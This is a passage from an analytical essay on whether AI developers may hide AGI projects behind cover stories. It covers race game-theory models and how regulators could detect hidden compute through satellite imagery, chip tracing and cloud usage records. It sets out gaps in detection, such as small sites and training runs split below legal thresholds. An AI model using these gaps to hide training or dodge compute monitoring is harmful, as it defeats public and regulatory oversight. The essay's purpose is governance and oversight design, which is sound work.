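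Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), offers a better reason to want outsiders. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. They can see when a model fails to prove a theorem, for example, but a model with a hidden fault may work well for months. If insiders tend to be optimistic, their optimism will distort their judgement of safety more, and outsiders can help correct it. Bostrom presents this as plausible speculation. It supports Kokotajlo's third step but doesn't show that a small group will *probably* fail.

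The fourth step doesn't depend on anyone starting with bad intentions. The leaders could ask the AGI to help them take over the US government, but Kokotajlo also describes a milder temptation. They might fear being put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid a trial. Publicity would give legislators, courts and voters a chance to respond while they still could, although the temptation would remain because the company would still control the model.

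If the argument works, it counts against any prolonged secrecy about AGI, including the lawful silence of a well-known developer. A cover project is worse because it also misleads outsiders who might otherwise have asked to check what was being built.

### What Kokotajlo would have companies disclose

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad. He feared it would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be whoever neglected safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now expects the race to happen anyway, and thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

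He also says his earlier view of openness was too simple, because he had imagined a choice between publishing a model's code and weights or keeping nearly everything secret. He now wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people making the decisions. He also wants scientists to be able to study the systems without terrorists getting the weights.

He first proposes that the heads of AI companies publicly state that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, if it turned out to be possible, and promise not to do it. Companies would then make commitments, backed by regulation, that would be hard to keep while hiding an AGI. Once a model reached an agreed score on certain tests, its developer would publish its internal models' best results on every ability of interest. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every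 model the company was still using internally. The company would also publish a *safety case*, a document arguing that its systems aren't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval.

Kokotajlo estimates that all this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety work. The lower end is easy to believe. If 50 people did the work inside the company, 10,000 outsiders would be 200 times as many, though most would be part-time and would know the system less well. He concedes that the same few people would still make the final decisions and that some dangerous people would learn things sooner. He is more confident in his argument against secrecy than in any particular set of policies.

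A promise not to train AGI in secret wouldn't stop a company that was willing to lie, and nobody would think to ask a game studio to make one. But it would have some moral force, because a leader who had made it could no longer describe a hidden project as ordinary confidentiality. An employee who discovered the project would also have a clear promise to compare it with.

### Reasons to keep secrets

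The case for secrecy is strongest for a developer that is honest with itself, takes safety seriously and has good reason to fear others, such as thieves, governments and careless competitors. Its researchers may also think better in private. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asks which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, which is a better question than whether openness is good overall.

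The simplest reason for secrecy is to prevent theft and misuse. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed account of how a model designs a pathogen could help someone design one. Kokotajlo, too, would keep the weights private. These risks justify withholding weights, some methods and some test results from the public. They also give a company reason to be careful about what it puts in government files, which hackers may steal. But an official can know that a project exists without holding its weights.

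A cover might also improve security, because spies won't try to steal a model they don't know exists. This is probably the best security argument for active deception. But the Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against Congress than against Soviet spies, and a cover might likewise hide the work from the company's own government more reliably than from foreign hackers.

Companies can also use a legitimate reason for secrecy to hide too much. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that companies are pushing trade secret law beyond its original purpose of stopping competitors from taking valuable information, and often use it for open-ended concealment. Security is a good reason for a company not to publish its code, but the company needs a different reason to refuse to confirm to an official that the code exists.

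The argument that a company may deceive regulators because it cannot trust them is harder to rebut. An official might favour a rival, or hope to work for one, and pass on what the company says. A hostile government might seize the model. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation more likely by showing the government when and where to intervene. Governments do intervene suddenly, as when a directive forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

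A captured regulator gives the company a reason to withhold methods from that regulator and take its concerns to another agency, a court or Congress. A hostile government is a more serious problem, for example if the company's leaders have good evidence that the president would use their model to suppress political opponents. Most moral philosophers, apart from strict followers of Kant, accept that a lie can be justified if it prevents serious harm to innocent people. The usual example is someone who hides a refugee and lies to the police.

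The comparison fails because the person at the door didn't create the danger and has no honest way to protect the refugee. The company is creating the thing it fears the government will take, and it could stop. Its lie also exposes other people to whatever the model might do, while the lie about the refugee endangers hardly anyone but the person telling it.

The leaders would also be judging their own case. In *Lying*, her earlier book, Bok proposed asking whether the liar could defend the lie openly to reasonable people. A rule that companies may lie to any regulator they believe to be hostile would be hard to defend publicly, since companies under investigation often believe that. A cover story might be justified under a murderous dictatorship, if the project had begun before the danger was clear and the developer couldn't safely abandon or destroy its work, but that is a much narrower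 case than a company that distrusts the present administration.

A careful developer may also worry that a careless rival will overtake it. Bostrom imagines that the safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. If openness about code and science has kept several rivals close behind, the developer can't do that work without losing its lead, perhaps to someone who skips it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one.

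If secrecy does hold rivals back, that is a good reason to keep the methods from them, but not to mislead a regulator who can keep a secret. Bostrom worries most about openness over code and science, finds the effects of openness about capabilities mixed, and thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good so long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners. A cover project hides those goals, so his argument against full openness doesn't support using one.

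### Nondisclosure that everyone knows about

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, adopted one of the field's strictest secrecy policies in 2018. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

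One reason was that MIRI couldn't tell in advance which ideas were dangerous. Soares says MIRI's theories might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors in calculations that doesn't make computers any faster, in which case the institute should publish widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which was central to developing systems that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so by itself. Because nobody could be sure which, he favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

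The policy was also meant to help the researchers. Some of them had been shying away from ideas that might be dangerous, and reported thinking more freely in closed rooms where everyone knew nothing they said would be shared outside. Researchers could also spend less time explaining half-formed theories to people who, Soares thought, wouldn't yet find them useful.

Soares admitted that the decision would have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, get criticism from outside scientists and help other researchers. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the decision was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

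MIRI's reasons support keeping unfinished research from the public. They have little to do with regulators, since MIRI was doing theoretical work and wasn't training a frontier model. They don't support using a cover story either. MIRI told everyone that it was keeping secrets and why, which made the secrets shallow in Pozen's terms, and so donors could stop giving and scientists could decide whether to join. A company can usually get the benefits MIRI hoped for, including the freedom to think in private, without persuading anyone that it is doing something else.

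### People who never agreed to the risk

OpenAI is openly trying to build AGI, but nobody asked the public to approve the attempt. If the only wrong were putting people at risk without their consent, open and secret developers would both be guilty, and hiding the work behind a cover project would not make it any worse.

But people who know of a risk can protest, vote, sue, demand safety tests or press for the project to stop. They will often lose, and some will disagree about what to demand, but they will have taken part in the decision. Pozen describes a similar argument from the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who say that citizens can at least challenge the keepers of a shallow secret but are at the mercy of those who keep a deep one. Gutmann and Thompson were writing about government, but their argument also applies to a private company whose project might do as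 much harm as a government could.

The deception is wrong even if no accident happens. Suppose the leaders of the game company believe their model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths. They may sincerely think the possible medical benefits outweigh this, and they may be right. But they have made the choice for a million people who might have chosen differently, and who can't check whether the real chance is one in 10,000 or one in ten.

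One argument for secrecy is that it might leave people better off if the public would otherwise panic or ban a project that would have saved many lives. This could happen, because voters can misjudge new technology. Bostrom mentions that some people see the European debates over genetically modified crops this way, while others think decisions about advanced AI are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. The argument is less convincing when the people keeping the secret stand to gain from it. A company that expects to own the first AGI has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the public is too irrational to be told.

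Developers can wrong the public just by staying silent about AGI, because people can't protect themselves from a danger they know nothing about. A cover project adds to the wrong by giving people a false reason not to worry.

### Employees who don't know what they are building

Most of the game company's employees believe they are making a game. Some of them maintain the chips the hidden team uses to train its model, or write software the team borrows. The company has used their work for a purpose they might have refused to support.

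Secrecy at work doesn't always involve this wrong. Most people on the Manhattan Project didn't know what they were making, but they knew the project was secret war work and that nobody would explain it. They had agreed, at least roughly, to not knowing. Vladimir Pasechnik had made no such agreement when the Soviet defence ministry misled him about the purpose of his own laboratory.

Scheppele's objection to deep secrets applies especially well to a job, because she was thinking mainly of private dealings such as contracts. An employee trades her time for pay and a certain kind of work. If the company has lied about the work, she can't properly compare the job with others, ask for more money because of the risk, or turn it down on principle. By the time she finds out, she may have spent years on something she considers reckless, and other employers may not believe that she didn't know.

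The company also makes its employees unknowingly deceive others. An engineer who tells her friends, a journalist or an inspector that the chips run a game believes what she says, so she isn't lying, but the company is using her honesty to make its false account more convincing. This may be the most distinctive harm of a cover, since a company that only kept quiet wouldn't need its employees to mislead anyone.

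A developer with good security reasons for secrecy could avoid most of this by telling recruits that their work may support confidential AI research and that some of them will never learn the details. People who objected could turn down the job. The warning would reveal that the company does confidential AI research, but that is a problem only if the company wants to hide it.

### Telling officials in confidence

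A company can avoid both publishing everything and deceiving everyone by disclosing the project privately to the government. It could tell cleared officials that the project exists, what the model can do, how much computing it uses and why the company thinks it is safe, while keeping the weights and most technical details to itself. This is close to the targeted transparency that *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed. Bostrom notes that some developers might aim their disclosures at audiences they consider constructive.

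Disclosing the project to officials in confidence would address most of the concerns about thieves and rivals, provided the officials can protect what they receive. It would also give somebody outside the company a chance to object. Employees would still need an honest description of their jobs, and the public would still rely on others to judge the risk. But legislators and courts often handle confidential matters on the public's behalf, and few people think every military or commercial secret should be published.

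The main objection is that the officials may help keep the secret. Kokotajlo fears that a president who knew of the project would become "a fellow conspirator so to speak". The White House could help prevent leaks and discredit anyone who spoke out. The president would lack the expertise to judge the company's safety case, and would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak. Officials would also want to use the model. The military might want help winning the next war, and others might want help countering foreign propaganda.

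So the choice of officials can matter more than their number. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House know, they are likely to have a similar outlook. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers find out, they may object because assassination is illegal, and take their objection to others.

For AGI, that suggests informing others besides the White House and the intelligence agencies. A safety institute could test the model, a congressional committee could question both the company and the administration, and an independent inspector could hear from employees. The Manhattan Project shows how easily oversight can become a formality. A few congressional leaders knew enough to help fund the bomb, but they could hardly check the work of the people who briefed them. Officials need the time and expertise to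 evaluate the project and the authority to reject it.

The public could also learn that the confidential arrangement exists. Pozen calls this second-order disclosure and includes it among his remedies for government secrecy. A government could announce that it had received a confidential report on an advanced AI project, name the bodies reviewing it and set a date for releasing more. Reporters and legislators would then know to ask about the project, which a company with a cover story wants to prevent. The announcement might reveal too much if only one company could be running the project, but a regular report covering several developers would reduce that problem.

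None of this helps a company that trusts no official, but that company can still decide not to build AGI. Its leaders would probably reply that a less careful company would then build it first, so the hidden project makes everyone safer. This is the most serious reason they could offer for the deception, but it depends on how their rivals would behave.

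## Does hiding progress from rivals make a race less dangerous?

The leaders of a hidden project might argue that if rivals knew how close the project was to succeeding, everyone would cut corners on safety to finish first. Researchers have studied this idea with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models give some support to keeping capabilities private, but much less to using a cover project, especially if rivals later discover it.

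### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on a simple model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has six quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- *μ* (mu) determines how much skill matters. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping its precautions, so if *μ* is large, skill usually decides the race.
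- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- *d* is the gap in capability between the top two teams, which the paper writes as Δ.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

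Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below *s*. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − 0.2 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5*s*. The follower therefore competes if *s* − 0.2 is greater than 0.5*s*, that is, if *s* is above 0.4.

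The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 0.4, at which the follower expects 0.2 whether it competes or not. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying out. In general, the follower does better by competing when *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *d*/*e*. This matches the paper's formula, in which the leader's safety is *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

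In this example the leader wins the race and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If the gap between the leader and the follower is only 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the gap is 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution. Knowing that a race is close is dangerous because the leader sees that the follower could get ahead by cutting its safety slightly, so the leader cuts its own safety first. The percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't estimates for real AI projects.

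### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and every team chooses the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*). In the second, each team knows only its own capability and chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In the third, every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and the leader chooses *d*/*e*. All three safety levels are capped at 1.

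The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Top of capability range (*μ*) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row of the table, but a company can't forget what its own models can do. It can only choose whether to tell others. Keeping the knowledge private is safer when *μ* is 2, but making it public is safer in the first row. The paper's abstract says that more information increases the danger, which is too simple, as the paper itself notes when discussing low enmity and low *μ*.

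When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, because a strong team expects to win anyway. A reckless winner is then likely only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger arises if the top two teams are close, even if both are very capable. As skill becomes more important, races in which every team is weak become rare faster than races in which the top two are close.

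### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and includes luck as well. A quantity called *decisiveness* measures how reliably the higher score wins. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 50% of the time if decisiveness is 0, 62% if it is 5 and 99% if it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results for public information approach those of the 2013 model.

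This reverses the advice for many races, because unless decisiveness is high, a race is safer when both sides know each other's capabilities. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer below a decisiveness of about 6 and secrecy is safer above it. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even two closely matched states have less reason to do it. When capabilities are public, some states can also see that they are too far behind to bother racing.

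Nobody has measured decisiveness for AGI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify. They expect it to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If AI companies now know roughly how to build AGI, then in the model, keeping capabilities private makes the race less dangerous at the stage when a company would most want to hide them.

The historical examples in the paper also support both answers. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, also launched in 1957, was a real and public achievement, and it too made the Americans speed up. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and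 five more by 1990 without starting a race.

South Africa is the example that best supports secrecy, but it wasn't competing to build the first bomb. Secrecy also caused problems for the country, since its refusal to let inspectors into its reactors made the United States suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. Khrushchev's boast is the only one of the three examples that created a false belief, and it provoked the rival he hoped to discourage. The game company would be understating its abilities, so its lie might have the opposite effect while people believed it.

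### A rival nobody knows about

All these models vary what the teams know, but no team in them can mislead the others about itself. Even when capabilities are private, each team knows how many others are racing, whereas the game company's rivals don't know it is in the race.

The 2013 model can be extended to this case. Suppose the game company has one rival, which thinks it is alone and so takes full precautions. If the game company is ahead by 0.2, it can also take full precautions and still win, whereas in the open race it had a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If it is behind by 0.2, it can win with a safety level just under 0.8. On these assumptions, the cover makes everyone much safer.

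But real AI companies have rivals they know about. Suppose two known companies are only 0.05 apart, and the game company is secretly 0.2 ahead of the better one. The two known companies race each other, and the better one cuts its safety to 0.1. To beat it, the game company must cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If everyone had known about the game company, it could have won with a safety of 0.4. The cover makes things worse here because the known companies take risks to beat each other without realising that both are behind the game company.

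The hidden company is also an extra competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. The game company's leaders could therefore help make the race safer by staying out of it.

*On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) models deception about capability. The stronger player at first behaves so that its opponent can't detect its advantage, and must then decide when to reveal it. But the games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss and no outcome is a disaster for both. The model can therefore show when deception helps the deceiver, but not whether it makes anyone else safer.

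All the race models also assume that a team can choose how safe to be. Kokotajlo worries that a small secret team may want to be safe but not know how. If he is right, hiding the project could make it less safe even while reducing the pressure to cut corners.

### What happens when rivals find out

Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. This is the main drawback of secrecy, and more recent work explains how it arises.

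*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that could both hold back to a safe pace. Each is willing to do so because it expects the other to notice and race too if it speeds up. The paper then adds a fixed delay before outsiders see a firm's new capability, so a firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond. If the safe pace is half of full speed, six months of hidden racing produces a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and two years produces a lead worth a year.

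If the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms race however long the delay is. If the risk is high enough, they can hold back even with a long delay, because racing is too dangerous for the firm that does it. At risk levels in between, they can hold back only if the delay is short. A cover project is designed to make the delay as long as possible, so at these levels it could prevent restraint that both firms would prefer.

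The model probably understates the problem for AGI, because it assumes that a capability creates risk only once a company deploys it. A hidden AGI could be dangerous while the company was still using it only internally.

Discovery could also change what rivals believe about each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may never stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan). When trust is high, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

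The paper doesn't include a firm that gets caught lying, but it fairly clearly implies that a rival would have good reason to think the game company was the type that never stops if it learned the company had spent two years training models behind a video game. The rival might also doubt the company's later promises, even if they were true, and wonder whether other firms had covers. Greater openness wouldn't immediately solve this. When trust is moderate, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, although very quick detection restores the reason to stop first.

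A hidden project creates some danger even before anyone confirms it exists, because secrecy can make a suspected project look more advanced than it is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere belief that an adversary is months from AGI could destabilise international relations, because rivals would act on rumours. The same happened with the first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

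### Would an announcement make rivals race harder?

The usual argument for hiding progress is that announcing it would provoke rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some support. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. In the main analysis of 338 people, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, though this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

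The experiment supported neither hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance, and they found these patterns only in later, exploratory analysis. The participants weren't running AI companies, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. The experiment also didn't compare people who could see their opponent's progress with people who couldn't, so it doesn't show that hiding progress would have made them more careful.

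Kokotajlo replies that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. This seemed more convincing before September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development that month, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Firms that might slow down could also decide to speed up instead. Even a firm already working at full speed could respond to an announcement by doing fewer safety tests, as in the 2013 model.

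But the possibility of a slowdown adds little to the case for a cover. If rivals are already racing as hard and as recklessly as they can, hiding progress can't calm them. If they are holding back, a secret project takes advantage of their restraint and may end it when they find out. A cover would help most if rivals were holding back only because they didn't know about the project, and they never found out.

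Foreign governments may well learn of a hidden project. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in games that simulated an AI race. The games show what players thought plausible, not how often such theft would happen. Soviet spies did, however, learn a great deal about the Manhattan Project. Rival companies are probably worse at spying than the Soviet Union was, so a cover might fool them for longer. Announcing progress can also help these companies by suggesting which research directions work and persuading investors to pay for more chips.

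Telling a regulator in confidence has neither effect. In the models, teams cut corners because of what they know or suspect about their competitors, so a regulator who keeps the company's secrets doesn't make the race any closer.

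## Can regulators find the computers and tell what they are used for?

If a company won't tell regulators about its project, they have to find the computers themselves and then work out what the computers are used for. Regulators could probably find 100,000 chips in one place, because a site that size uses as much electricity as a small city and has to get rid of the heat. Finding out what the chips compute is much harder. Most of the methods that could show this need the company's cooperation, and several don't exist yet.

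### Finding the building

Nearly all the electricity that goes into an AI chip comes out as heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that a warehouse doesn't. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch, a non-profit research group, uses this equipment to find and measure sites for its public survey. Its analysts search satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and work back from that to the site's power and number of chips.

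At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch warns that real capacity could be twice or half what its model predicts, though it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. The method also fails for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

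Permit applications and news reports can also help identify data centres. Backup generators burn diesel, so a builder normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. When Epoch's analysts read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

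Images can also show that a company's statement was false or careless. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, although the company had permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after the public complained.

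In both cases people already knew where the site was. According to the Federation's report, analysts probably could not reliably pick out even a very large data centre from images alone without knowing its location, because many of the buildings look generic. Heat-detecting cameras may help. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can make out warm features about 3.5 metres across, which might be enough to show whether a building is in use, but the report describes this as a subject for future research.

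Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how visible data centres of different sizes would be. The table combines these estimates with how long each site would take to do the game company's 90-day training run, using the same assumptions as before.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | Chance of finding it | Time for the same training run |
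|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | High, and the site is difficult to conceal | 90 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on so small a building | Good, unless the owner is hiding it | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Poor | 25 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Very low | 250 years |

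A site with 10,000 chips is easier to spot than one with 1,000, mainly because of its cooling. The larger site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, roughly the size of a supermarket, but it gives off enough heat to justify cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 chips can use ordinary chillers, which would not attract attention.

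Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure on a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. They point out that one test doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They are much less sure about owners who try to hide their sites, and can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips in that case.

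Electricity records are another clue, if the utility will share them. A data centre draws a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A utility can therefore tell an official that a customer's power use is unusual without knowing that the customer runs AI chips.

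The last column of the table shows that the sites that are hardest to find are also far too slow for now, but this could change as developers learn to train models with less compute. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 1,000 chips could match the result of the game company's run in about 11 months instead of 25 years. More capable models would exist by then, but a model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous.

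A company could also try to link many small sites, as Tegmark's Omegas did with their scattered data centres. Ordinary training methods make this difficult because they require the chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, which is why developers put the chips in one place.

### Following the chips

A regulator could start with the factories that make the chips. Almost all advanced AI chips depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. With so few suppliers, somebody usually has a record of where each chip was first sent.

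Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in a general category for China, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

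The limit is too high to rule out a project like the game company's, whose 100,000 chips would be only a tenth of the million missing chips. But these estimates rely on public information. A government that could require sales records from Nvidia and its resellers would start with a much better list, although it would still have to trace chips that the first buyer resold.

Regulators can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch's survey of data centres located 15% of the chips, but this percentage is out of date, and they set it beside a newer total. The percentage dates from November 2025, when, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes Epoch's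 website as saying that the survey covered 15%.

The survey has since grown quickly. It covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% by 3 December. The latest estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts.

The half that Epoch doesn't cover isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, started with the United States and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Its coverage tripled in about a year, so it probably just hasn't looked for many of the missing sites yet. But Epoch says it is more likely to miss sites below 100 MW, and the game company's data centre would be about that size.

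### A building in plain sight

The game company doesn't need to hide its data centre. It can apply for the permits in its own name, buy the chips openly and invite journalists to the opening. Satellite images would confirm that the building is there, and sales records would confirm that the company owns 100,000 chips, but neither would show whether the company is using the chips for games or to develop artificial general intelligence.

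To detect a cover project, officials mainly need to know what the chips are computing, and public methods tell them very little about that. Satellite images show the roofs of buildings but not what the computers inside are doing. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it may still not know who uses the computers or what share each customer has. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, because most frontier developers rent them, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

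Epoch AI has also begun to estimate AI chip use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, using the companies' statements about power, financial filings and analysts' estimates, but it wouldn't include a game studio used as a cover.

A large cluster isn't suspicious in itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Thousands of firms use chips for recommendations, advertising, scientific work and business software. If officials investigated every company that owns a large cluster but isn't a frontier developer, most of the companies they investigated would be innocent.

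An official also couldn't learn much by playing the game. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking a company's public AI products wouldn't reveal models it uses only internally. The game's characters might run on a small, harmless model while the company trained the hidden one on nearby servers.

### What a cloud provider can see

If the game company rented its chips from a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, instead of owning them, an independent business would know something about how the company used them.

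Cloud companies already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. A stricter identity check, known in banking as *know your customer*, would try to establish who really controls an account. It can reveal that a customer is a game company, or a shell company owned by one, but not what the customer is doing with the chips.

Seferis and Fist explain that providers also know from usage records how many chips a customer reserved and for how long, how much data moved between the machines, how much entered and left the cluster, and how much energy the work used. Some also record how busy each chip was. Providers normally don't look at the customer's code or data, for privacy reasons.

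These records may be enough to recognise a training run, even one that a customer has split up to stay below a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist call such splitting *compute structuring*, after the practice of breaking a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. A customer might run the parts one after another, run them at the same time in different places, or try to disguise the work as something else.

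The detection method has two stages. First, the provider checks each job's total compute, speed in operations per second, and rate of data transfer between machines against a limit for each. The provider labels a job as training if it exceeds all three limits, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. Second, the provider adds together a customer's labelled jobs that ran in sequence, or that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

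If the game company split its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP into four jobs of 7.5 × 10^25, each would fall below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. But Seferis and Fist suggest labelling individual jobs at a much lower level, around 10^24, so the provider would notice all four and find that they total three times the threshold.

A limit on computing speed would expose the company sooner. Seferis and Fist want the limit low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model, by which time the field would have advanced. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second. The game company's chips do 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, about 40 times as many, so the provider could flag the job on its first day.

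A customer can disguise a training run by adding fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs, so the run still exceeds the limits. A company that trains a large model to forecast the weather would exceed them too, but Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they would rather inspect some innocent customers than miss a guilty one.

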